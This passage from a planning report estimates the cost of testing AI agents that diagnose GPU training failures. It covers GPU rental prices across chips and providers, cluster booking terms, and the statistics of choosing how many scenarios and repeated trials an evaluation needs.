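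Prices for newer chips rose too. Digital Citizen put the B200 at just under $5 in January 2026 and at $5.50 to $5.80 by summer. According to Silicon Data figures reported by 钛媒体, the price of a B200 rose between May and November by 28% for immediate rental, 22% for a 12-month contract and 14% for a 24-month one. The increase was largest for the shortest commitments, which are the kind testers need because they use a cluster for days. The price of using AI models fell over the same year (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so the cluster's share of a test's cost has probably grown.

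The first clear signs of a reversal appeared in late November. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15–15.50 to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5, below the going rate of $6.53. Parekh, who collected these reports, adds that Ornn's B300 index had fallen 24% since mid-October, while its H200 index had fallen 16% and its B200 index about 9% since early November.

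The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers were also noticing AI startups with more servers than they needed. These startups could be useful to a tester because they have reason to accept short bookings to recover some of what they spent.

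This fall may not last. In the week to 28 November, the prices that EconoTimes follows rose by 2.1% for the H100, 4.7% for the B200 and 14.7% for the H200, and fell only for the B300. Scarcity is unlikely to explain the H200's rise, because SpaceX was then trying to rent out 50,000 H200s at a discount. The index is more likely noisy, so one week's reading is a poor basis for a budget.

Prices could rise or fall in 2027. Akash Network expects newer chips to become 10% to 20% more expensive, but it has an interest in higher prices because it sells capacity. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and notes that new US limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips may leave more chips for American renters. Both changes should lower prices unless demand grows as fast.

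### Whether large clusters cost more per GPU

The indexes do not show whether 1,024 GPUs on a fast network cost more per GPU than 16. The direct evidence comes from people with a financial interest. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is one of the sellers, says in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) that rents are rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that do not need them. Gavin Baker, an early investor in NVIDIA, says that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs cannot find enough even when they offer more than November's prices.

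SpaceX's own prices complicate this account. Until its November cut, small renters paid more per GPU than customers such as Anthropic and Google, and the cut brought them roughly level. Both claims can be true, since large customers get volume discounts and fast networks cost more, but they give no basis for a fixed surcharge per GPU. AWS lists no such surcharge. Before October, it charged $5.191 per GPU for H100s in its main US regions, whether rented singly or in an eight-GPU server, and it lists no separate rate for larger blocks.

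An ordinary price for whole nodes is a fair starting point for the medium cluster, if the quote includes the fast network. The large reference cluster has 1,024 GPUs, the size at which Baker sees a shortage, so a planner should treat it mainly as a problem of availability. The planner should get a quote before designing scenarios that need this cluster, because the hourly price hardly matters if nobody will rent out 128 connected nodes for less than a month.

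### What a newer chip adds to the test

At the prices that EconoTimes gives, a medium episode costs about $1,133 on H100s, $2,642 on H200s, $3,656 on B200s and $4,166 on B300s. Most scenarios gain little from the more expensive chips. A job whose GPUs start their exchanges in different orders will hang on any of them, and an overloaded storage system or a process that has run out of memory is much the same problem to diagnose. The H200 is especially hard to justify at EconoTimes's price, which is more than twice the H100's, because August's posted prices put it only 32% higher.

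The price gaps between GPU generations are also unstable. According to Tunguz, an investor who tracks the market, the B200 was more expensive than the H200 when it arrived in September 2025, but the difference had shrunk to $0.28 an hour by November and widened again to $1.80 by the following spring. A planner who relied on last quarter's price gap could easily choose the wrong chip.

Newer hardware is worth paying for when the fault depends on it. New chips come with their own drivers and error messages, and an agent that does well on the H100 may have learned from years of public discussion of its faults. The layout of the machine can differ too. AWS offers the B200 in "UltraServers", which join 36 or 72 GPUs across several servers through a fast connection. A fault in that connection can affect several servers at once without disrupting the ordinary network, and a cluster of eight-GPU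 H100 nodes cannot reproduce it.

Testing on an UltraServer need not be expensive. Before October, AWS charged $10.582 per GPU-hour for UltraServers, less than for B200s in ordinary servers, so three hours on the 36-GPU version came to about $1,143. That is slightly less than a medium H100 episode at the reference price, though AWS sells only whole reservations. If part of an UltraServer degrades, AWS notifies the customer but generally leaves the machines running. To have the part repaired, the customer must shut down every server in the block, so an unplanned fault can stop the whole test suite.

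A sensible test suite runs on H100s and uses newer chips only for the scenarios that need them. Its score then supports claims about how well an agent diagnoses training failures on eight-GPU nodes, and weaker claims about the rack-sized systems that are replacing those nodes.

### Choosing a planning price and a range

The low estimate is the lowest credible price for suitable capacity, the middle estimate is a current market reading, and the high estimate is the published price of a short reservation on a fast network. For the H100, these are $2.74 per GPU-hour (completed neocloud rentals, reported by EconoTimes), $3.08 (Silicon Data) and $5.19 (AWS).

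Estimating prices for the other chips takes more judgement. For the H200, the middle estimate is the going rate of $6.53, and the low estimate is SpaceX's offer of about $5. For the B200, the middle estimate is the midpoint of the four indexes, $7.77, and the low estimate is the lowest index, $6.62. The B300 has the weakest evidence. Its middle estimate comes from one index reading, and its low estimate is August's posted median.

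| Chip | Planning price | Range | Medium episode | Range for a medium episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.08 | $2.74–5.19 | $1,183 | $1,052–1,993 |
| H200 | $6.53 | $5.00–6.87 | $2,508 | $1,920–2,636 |
| B200 | $7.77 | $6.62–12.36 | $2,984 | $2,542–4,744 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $7.98–14.04 | $4,166 | $3,064–5,391 |

The H100 range extends further above $3.08 than below it because the final price is more likely to exceed that figure than to fall below it. A tester is a small customer who wants many connected nodes for a short time, which is one of the least attractive bookings for a seller. A budget based on $3.08 therefore needs enough in reserve to pay $5.19. That reserve would also cover a repeat of the 41% rise in one-year contract prices, which would take $3.08 to $4.34.

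A seller's written quote replaces the planning price. The quote should state how many nodes share one fast network, the shortest booking the seller accepts, and who pays for the hours lost when a node fails on its own.

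## Deciding how many scenarios and repeated trials are enough

A medium episode costs about $1,183 at the reference price, so the number of episodes determines most of the bill. How many are needed depends on what the tester wants to know. A few episodes can show that an agent is able to find a slow network link, but several hundred may not be enough to rank two agents of similar ability.

| Question | Independent episodes |
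|---|---|
| What is the agent's success rate, to within 10 points? | 97 |
| What is it to within 5 points? | 385 |
| Which of two agents is better, if they solve 50% and 70%? | 93 each |
| Which is better, if they solve 50% and 60%? | 388 each |
| Can the agent do this at all? | A few |

The figures apply only when every episode uses a different scenario, drawn at random from a large pool. The reference suite runs each of its 40 scenarios five times, so its 200 episodes provide much less information than 200 independent ones would.

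### Measuring one success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that nobody sees. Suppose an agent would correctly diagnose a share *p* of all the scenarios in such a set. A tester who draws *n* of them and runs each once will get a somewhat different score with each draw. The standard deviation of that score, known as its standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. For a margin of *d* either way, the tester therefore needs

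**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²**

The tester does not know *p* in advance, so the safe assumption is 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. A margin of 10 points then requires 0.9604 / 0.01 = 96.04 episodes, which rounds up to 97. A margin of 5 points requires 385, about four times as many.

Showing that an agent exceeds a required success rate can also take many trials. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies, gives the example of an agent that must succeed more than 85% of the time and has succeeded in 90% of its trials. After 50 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 trials, but at 200 the bottom of the interval is above 85%.

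### Telling two agents apart

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. The tester may see a difference that isn't there, which the usual 5% significance level limits to one time in 20, or may miss a real one. A test with 80% power misses a real difference of the stated size one time in five. If the two agents' true success rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, with average *p̄*, and each runs on its own random scenarios, then each needs

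**n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²**

For 50% against 60% this gives about 388 episodes per agent, and for 50% against 70% about 93.

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave one machine-learning task to six pairings of agent and language model, 52 times each. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, even though the task was scored on a continuous scale, which usually gives more information than a pass or a fail.

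### Why a repeat is worth less than a new scenario

If an agent has found a dead network card once, it will probably find it again, so a second trial of that scenario adds little to what the tester knows about the agent in general. The amount it adds depends on the correlation between trials of the same scenario, called the intraclass correlation (ICC), which runs from 0 to 1. At an ICC of 1, the agent always gets the same result on a given scenario, so five trials provide only as much information as one. At an ICC of 0, five trials of one scenario provide as much information as one trial of each of five new scenarios.

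The ICC compares two kinds of variance. Some scenarios are harder for the agent than others (variance between scenarios, *σ_b²*), and the agent's result on any one scenario changes from trial to trial (variance within scenarios, *σ_w²*). The ICC is the first divided by the sum of both. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score over *n* scenarios with *k* trials each:

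**variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nk)**

More trials shrink only the second term. Dividing this variance by that of *nk* independent episodes gives the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance:

**design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC**

With five trials per scenario and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The reference suite's 200 episodes are therefore equivalent to about 67 independent episodes (200 / 3), and the margin on an agent's success rate is ±12 points. A tester who treated all 200 episodes as independent would report ±7 points.

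| ICC | 200 episodes count as | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.3 | 91 | ±10.3 |
| 0.5 | 67 | ±12.0 |
| 0.77 | 49 | ±14.0 |
| 1 | 40 | ±15.5 |

Adding trials cannot make up for having too few scenarios. With an ICC of 0.5, even an unlimited number of trials on 40 scenarios would be only as precise as 80 independent episodes, with a margin of error of ±11 percentage points.

Nobody seems to have measured the ICC of agents that diagnose training failures, but Mustahsan and colleagues measured it on two other benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of document retrieval. They mostly ran each question 64 times. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 and was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest assistant tasks, of which the model solved 6.6%.

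*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of run-to-run variation among coding agents. It covers 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, with ten runs per bug for each agent and setting. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst run. The spread of these scores implies an ICC, which measures how consistently an agent solves the same bugs, of between 0.46 and 0.77 for most agents at the model makers' recommended settings. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not make the runs agree more, and several of the implied ICCs were lower.

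*DDBench*, the benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, is closer in subject to failure diagnosis, but it has no true repeats because each model attempted each case only once under each condition. Its statistical analysis does estimate how much the cases differ in difficulty. On a log-odds scale, the variance is 4.62 between cases and 0.93 between models. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between two models' results on the same case, and one model's repeated results on a case should be at least that strongly correlated. An ICC of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable planning value until a tester has measured a better one.

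All of this applies to claims about failures in general. If the tester only wants to claim something about these 40 scenarios, such as that a new version of an agent does better on them than the old one, differences in difficulty between scenarios no longer add uncertainty. Each repeat then counts as a full additional trial, and with an ICC of 0.5 the reference suite's margin shrinks from ±12 points to ±5. Bjarnason and colleagues plan for this narrower kind of claim when they calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent.

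### Scenarios that resemble one another

Two scenarios can be nearly as similar as two trials of the same scenario. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such similarity using school mathematics problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had 10 variants of each of 10 templates.

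Software bugs from the same code repository were much less alike. Forty bugs from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

A slow link planted on node 3 and another planted on node 11 are close to being variants of one template. A hang from a dead network card and a hang from mismatched collective calls are more like two bugs from one repository, because they share a symptom but take different reasoning to diagnose. A tester who makes 40 scenarios by moving eight faults around the cluster may get little more evidence than eight scenarios would give.

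The tester should also fix the mix of faults in advance, for example at 10 crashes, 12 hangs, 12 slowdowns and 6 cases of wrong numbers. Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels stayed constant, but only 58% of the time when it changed from one draw to the next.

### The best number of trials per scenario

If new scenarios cost nothing to prepare, it is best to run each one once before repeating any. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which 100 questions with four trials each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 trials each. But preparing each new scenario adds to the fixed costs.

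Let *S* be the cost of preparing a scenario and *E* the cost of running an episode. A suite of *n* scenarios with *k* trials costs n(S + kE), and its variance is proportional to (ICC + (1 − ICC)/k) / n. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the product of (S + kE) and (ICC + (1 − ICC)/k) is lowest, which happens at

**k = √[(S / E) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]**

The table rounds the result to a whole number of trials.

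| Preparing a scenario costs as much as | ICC 0.3 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 episode | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 episodes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 episodes | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 episodes | 8 | 5 | 3 |

With an ICC of 0.5, the reference suite's five trials are the best choice only if preparing a scenario costs 25 times as much as running it once. Preparation would then cost about $3,700 per scenario on the small cluster, which is plausible, about $29,600 on the medium one, which is less plausible, and about $237,000 on the large one. Five trials therefore make sense for small episodes, but for larger ones it is better to use more scenarios with one or two trials each.

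Choosing a slightly wrong number of scenarios and trials has little effect on the margin of error. If preparing a scenario costs about $4,700, as much as four medium episodes, a tester could run 60 scenarios with two trials each for the price of the reference suite. These would count as 80 independent episodes, compared with 67 for the reference suite, and would reduce the margin from ±12 points to ±11.

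Miller also shows this diminishing return. If the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the ICC is one third. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

At least some scenarios need a second trial, because the tester cannot estimate the ICC without one. An estimate from two trials is rough and tends to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest assistant tasks, Mustahsan and colleagues got an ICC of 0.43 from two trials and 0.30 from 64.

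### Giving both agents the same scenarios

Comparing two agents costs less when both face the same faults. Scenarios that both agents solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores, so luck in choosing easy or hard scenarios largely cancels out.

The number of scenarios then depends on how often the agents' results differ. If they differ on a share *ψ* of scenarios, and the gap between the success rates is *δ*, the number of pairs is

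**n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²**

Suppose two agents run the same scenarios and their results differ on 30% of them, with only the first agent succeeding on 20% and only the second on 10%, so their success rates are 10 points apart. Comparing them takes about 233 scenarios, or 466 episodes, instead of the 776 episodes needed if every episode used a separate scenario. Because both agents use the same injection code, the tester also prepares 233 scenarios instead of 776.

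A 30% rate of disagreement between two agents may be optimistic. In *DDBench*, even the same model got a different result in 85 of 310 paired runs (27%) when given extra debugging notes. With an ICC of 0.5 and a success rate near 50%, two runs of one agent on the same scenario would differ 25% of the time, so a 30% rate implies that the two agents find almost exactly the same scenarios hard. If their results were unrelated, they would differ about half the time, and pairing would save no episodes.

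Miller extends the paired calculation to repeated trials. The smallest gap that a suite can detect with 80% power is

**δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / n]**

where *ω²* is how much the gap between the agents' true success rates varies from scenario to scenario, and *σ_A²* and *σ_B²* are the within-scenario variances of the two agents. For the reference suite, with an ICC of 0.5 and success rates near 50%, the smallest gap is about 13 points if the agents are as alike as in the 30% example. It is about 19 points if their success rates across scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, and about 24 if they run on different scenarios. Forty scenarios with five trials each cannot reliably separate an agent that solves 50% from one that solves 60%.

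*DDBench*, which has a suite of about this size, compared two models on its 31 hardest cases using a paired bootstrap. A program drew 31 cases at random from that set, allowing repeats, and used both models' results on each drawn case to calculate the gap between them. It did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the gaps showed how much of the originally measured gap could be due to chance.

The method could tell the models apart in 6 of 15 pairs. It clearly separated Claude Opus 4.6 from GLM 5, which scored 22.6 points lower. A gap of about 19 points was enough to rank GLM 5 above GLM 4.7 but not Opus 4.6 above Kimi K2.5, presumably because the second pair's results differed on more cases. With 15 comparisons, a tester should also expect an occasional false positive, and *AgentAssay* uses a stricter significance threshold when it runs many tests at once.

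The same 31 cases gave a much firmer answer about whether the debugging notes were useful, because the results from all ten models could be combined. The notes raised Opus 4.6's pass rate by 12.9 points, which could have been chance. A regression over all 620 runs, controlling for the difficulty of each case and the ability of each model, found that the notes multiplied the odds of success by 4.2, an effect very unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who wants to know whether a diagnostic tool helps agents in general could likewise spread the budget over several agents.

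When a suite repeats trials, the bootstrap should draw whole scenarios with all their trials. Drawing single episodes counts repeated trials of the same scenario as independent evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

### Intervals that hold for small samples

The margins so far rely on the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning but poor for reporting results from a small suite. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer.

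The usual formula's failure is easiest to see when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent solves 40 out of 40 scenarios, the formula gives 100% ± 0, as if failure were impossible. If it solves 8 out of 10, the formula gives 55% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate toward 50% and stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is 91% to 100% in the first example and 49% to 94% in the second.

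Neither remedy accounts for repeated trials. In another simulation, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions and found that the standard correction for groups also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. For average success, Qiu offers a simpler correction that multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using an ICC estimated from other data. On tests with few templates or repositories, this brought the share of intervals containing the true value back to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates gave only 85% with ten templates.

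### Partial credit

A fractional score can give partial credit to an agent that finds the right node but blames the wrong component. Such scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance would be a third of that of a pass-or-fail score with a 50% pass rate, and a 10-point margin of error would require 33 independent episodes instead of 97. The tester has to calculate the standard error from the scores themselves because, as Miller notes, the pass-or-fail formula would make the interval too wide.

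In practice the saving is often smaller, because agents tend either to find the key to a problem or to miss it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software and awards points for completed steps, reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, used graded scores on scientific tasks and ran every agent configuration five times. Even among serious attempts, 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. An average of 42% of configurations per task finished in some runs but not in others, so a tester also has to decide in advance how to score an unfinished run.

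The scoring rule also has to reflect how well the agent diagnoses failures. If an agent earns half the points for listing every healthy node correctly, the scores will be steady but will measure diagnosis poorly.

### Stopping early

A tester can stop running trials once the results are clear. *AgentAssay* does this with a sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s. After each trial, the tester updates a running total of how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another, and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit.

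Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop, a fixed-length test takes about 101 trials. The formulas in *AgentAssay* give an average of about 54 trials for the sequential test, whether or not the rate has dropped. The average rises to about 78 if the true rate is 85%, and a single test can run well past 101. The tester therefore saves about half on average but must budget for a much longer test.

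*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only when the number of questions is chosen in advance. A tester who checks five times along the way and stops at the first significant result has a false-alarm rate of about 14%, not 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by using a series of somewhat wider intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks.

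*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a stopping rule for testing whether a coding agent's latest change had made a program faster. The test compared running times before and after the change on newly generated inputs. It checked the evidence after 10 pairs of measurements, then after every five more, until it had an answer or reached 150 pairs. The rule would be easy to adapt to a cluster test by using pairs of episodes, one from each agent.

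*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that stopping decisions can be unreliable if the tester chooses later questions based on earlier results, or if the model changes during the test. A tester should therefore shuffle the scenarios beforehand and use a fixed version of the model. The tester should also run every scenario once before repeating any, because the simple sequential test treats trials as independent. Stopping early cannot recover the cost of scenarios already prepared, and it may save no money on a prepaid booking.

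### Why consistency costs more to measure

An engineer considering leaving an agent in charge overnight may care less about its average success rate than about whether it succeeds every time. The usual measure of this consistency is pass^k, the probability that all *k* trials on a scenario succeed.

The share of tasks an agent solves in every repeated trial can be far below its average success rate. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of bugs on an average attempt but only 15.5% in all five attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% over eight.

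The average success rate does not show how consistent an agent is. An agent that succeeds in 60% of trials has a pass^5 of 60% if it always gets the same result on a given scenario, but 8% if every trial has an independent 60% chance of success. Measuring pass^5 requires running every scenario at least five times, and each set of five episodes yields only one observation, which is whether all five succeeded. Measuring the average to within 10 points can take 97 episodes, while the same precision can take 485 episodes for pass^5 and 776 for pass^8, because each of the 97 scenarios has to be repeated five or eight times.

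On the reference suite, pass^5 is estimated from 40 such observations, so its margin can be as wide as ±15 points. Extra trials help a little, because after ten trials of a scenario the tester can average over every possible set of five, as Bjarnason and colleagues did. An agent that succeeded in 8 of the 10 trials scores 22% on that scenario, because 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only successes.

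The cheapest measure of consistency is pass², the probability that an agent succeeds in both of two trials of the same scenario. It equals p² + ICC × p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so an agent with a p of 60% and an ICC of 0.5 succeeds in both trials on 48% of scenarios. The cost formula already gives two trials per scenario for many medium suites, so a tester may get this measure at no extra cost.

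### When a small suite is enough

A large difference between agents takes few episodes to detect. To distinguish an agent that solves 20% of scenarios from one that solves 80%, the formula for two agents gives 10 episodes each. An exact test, which is safer with so few episodes, needs a few more. A small suite is therefore enough to confirm the effect of a new diagnostic tool that a tester expects to greatly improve an agent's results. If the suite shows no improvement, the tool may still be useful, but it has not had the expected effect.

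Showing that an agent has an ability takes even less testing. On the medium cluster, an agent guessing which of the 16 nodes is faulty would be right one time in 16. It would have about a 1% chance of being right in at least two of three episodes, so two correct answers are good evidence that an agent is doing more than guessing. The three episodes cost about $3,550. The tester has to choose the scenarios beforehand and report every attempt, because guessing alone would produce about two successes in 30 attempts.

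Proving that an agent lacks an ability, or never does something harmful, is much harder. An agent that fails 10 independent episodes could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. An agent that never shuts down a healthy node in 40 scenarios might still do so in up to 7% of cases. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 episodes with no such shutdown.

A small suite is also the best way to plan a large one. Running ten scenarios twice with each of two agents takes 40 medium episodes and costs about $47,000. These episodes give a first estimate of the ICC and of how often the agents disagree. They also reveal faults that every agent or no agent solves, which don't help with ranking. The estimates will be rough, and Qiu cites research on medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the ICC precisely. Published results can provide some of the missing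 information. On the software benchmark, the scores of three earlier systems predicted how precisely a test would measure a typical new system nearly as well as the scores of ten did. Simulated episodes may further reduce the number of real ones needed if an agent's results on the two are closely related.

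## Adding up the full bill

At the reference price, GPU time for the 200 episodes of the reference suite costs about $30,000 on the small cluster, $237,000 on the medium one and $1.9 million on the large one.

| Cluster | GPU-hours per episode | GPU-hours for 200 episodes | Cost at $3.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 48 | 9,600 | $29,568 |
| Medium | 384 | 76,800 | $236,544 |
| Large | 3,072 | 614,400 | $1,892,352 |

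These amounts cover one agent and assume the tester can buy exactly the hours the suite needs. Adding staff, rehearsals, reruns and a human baseline brings the totals to about $303,000, $605,000 and $3.02 million, and booking terms can raise them further.

### How booking terms change the price

Run one after another, 200 three-hour episodes take 600 hours, or 25 days. AWS sells its Capacity Blocks in whole days up to 14 days and in whole weeks beyond that, according to AWS's *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks*. The shortest single block that holds the suite is therefore 28 days:

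16 nodes × 8 GPUs × 28 days × 24 hours = 86,016 GPU-hours

At AWS's US rates before its October revision, the block costs about $447,000 with H100s ($5.191 per GPU-hour) and $514,000 with H200s ($5.97). The H100 block costs $210,000 more than the reference figure. AWS's higher price accounts for $162,000 of that and the three extra days for $48,000.

The extra days are useful, though. A 25-day block would be slightly too short for the last episode, because AWS starts the shutdown half an hour early. A 28-day block has room for 23 more episodes, which the tester can use for reruns or as part of a human baseline. A tester who doesn't want the extra days can buy a 14-day block and an 11- or 12-day one, but the second block may use different machines, and the tester would then have to repeat the setup and checks.

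If the suite overruns, the tester can ask for more time, which AWS has allowed since 2024 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024). It would be unwise to count on an extension, because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company's large committed capacity is mostly sold out through 2027 (InfoQ, *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved*, 2026).

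AWS also lets customers reserve ordinary on-demand servers for a future date. For most server types, the minimum commitment is 14 days. Unlike a Capacity Block, this kind of reservation can be cancelled early, though AWS may charge a fee.

Renting by the hour avoids rounding. Nebius, a neocloud, was due to raise its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to a price list described in 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*. At $4.50, the medium suite's GPU time costs about $346,000, provided that 16 connected nodes are available whenever the tester needs them.

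Any of these figures can go out of date quickly. AWS raised the hourly price of an eight-GPU H200 server from $34.61 to $39.80 in January (Techzine, *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*) and by about another 20% in July (Converge Digest, *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026). The two increases added $141,000 to the price of the 28-day H200 booking, which would have cost $372,000 before them. Market prices can move even faster. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026), which would have added $45,000 to the cost of the medium suite.

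### Spoiled episodes

Sometimes the cluster breaks by itself during a test. At the mean time to failure of 7.9 hours that Kokolis and colleagues give for 1,024 GPUs, the chance of at least one unplanned failure in a three-hour episode is

1 − e^(−3/7.9) ≈ 32%

A cluster of 128 GPUs fails an eighth as often, so the chance of a failure during an episode is about 5%. On 16 GPUs it is 0.6%. The newer rate from Salpekar and colleagues is much lower and gives about 4% for a large episode and 0.5% for a medium one. Over the 28-day medium booking, the older rate implies about eleven unplanned failures and the newer rate about one. A planner doesn't know in advance which rate a rented cluster will resemble.

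Some failures don't ruin the measurement. If a node fails during the health checks or while the job is starting, the tester can replace it and carry on, because the agent hasn't seen anything yet. A failure during the reset causes a delay but doesn't affect the result. If a failure comes after the agent has submitted its diagnosis, the diagnosis is still valid, but the tester may be unable to confirm the repair.

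Failures while the agent is working are harder to judge. The tester can keep the episode if the failure did not affect the job or anything the agent looked at, such as a brief error on a spare node. If the failure stopped or slowed the job, the tester has to run the episode again, because the agent faced two faults and the answer key lists only one. An agent that correctly reports the unplanned failure deserves a note in the results, but its answer doesn't fit the scenario.

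The tester should write these rules down beforehand and have someone who hasn't seen the agent's answer apply them. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to blame a cluster fault when a favoured agent fails and overlook the same fault when that agent succeeds.

Reruns introduce a small bias even when they are done honestly. At the older failure rate, a 90-minute attempt on the large cluster has a 17% chance of meeting an unplanned failure, compared with 2% for a ten-minute attempt. Reruns therefore replace slow attempts more often than quick ones. If slow attempts are also less successful, the agent's score is slightly too high. Reporting how many episodes were rerun, and how long each had lasted, lets readers judge the size of the bias.

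The cost of spoiled episodes depends on how quickly the tester notices them. If the tester stops and restarts each one at the moment of failure, the large suite needs 22% more cluster time at the older rate, about $410,000, but only 2% more at the newer rate, about $35,000. Letting spoiled episodes run to the end before restarting them would roughly double both amounts.

An allowance of 5% of GPU time is reasonable for all three clusters. It roughly matches the older rate on the medium cluster and the worst of the recent rates on the large one. On the small cluster, where hardware will rarely fail, it will mostly cover the tester's mistakes, such as a planted fault that produced no symptoms.

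Adding a spare seventeenth node to the medium cluster costs about $14,800 over the suite, more than the reruns are likely to cost. But without a spare, one dead node can stop the whole suite until the provider replaces it, and any prepaid time keeps running out while the suite is stopped.

The agent's model can also spoil an episode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the model's safeguards send many cybersecurity queries to a less capable model. An agent that scans network ports or traces system calls could plausibly trigger them. The tester should record which model answered each request, because the score may otherwise reflect the work of two models.

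### What thinking costs and what tokens cost

While the agent processes input and generates tokens, the GPUs cost $0.82 a minute on the small cluster, $6.57 on the medium one and $52.57 on the large one. The tokens usually cost much less.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are two of the strongest public models. Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Astra costs the same, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). An agent resends its whole history to the model with each request, so most of its tokens are repeated input. Both companies cache that input and charge far less to reuse it, $0.20 per million tokens for Fable and $0.40 for Astra.

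If 80% of the tokens are cached input, 15% new input and 5% output, a million tokens cost about $3.50. A run of 2 million tokens, roughly the highest average among the agents that Clark and colleagues tested, would cost $7, about as much as a minute on the medium cluster. Without caching, the same run would cost $19.

Longer episodes use more tokens. Claude Code averaged 1.47 million tokens in runs that took about 12 minutes to reach a repair. At that pace, it would use about 11 million tokens in 90 minutes. Those tokens would cost $40 with caching, compared with $591 for the medium cluster. An allowance of $20 per episode covers 2 million tokens without caching or nearly 6 million with it.

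An agent that uses more tokens can therefore be cheaper to test. Without distractions, Codex with GPT-5.4 used 1.98 million tokens and took 6.3 minutes to reach a repair, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 used 0.81 million and took 12.9 minutes. At the prices above, Codex's extra tokens would cost $4 to $11, but the time it saved would be worth $43 on the medium cluster.

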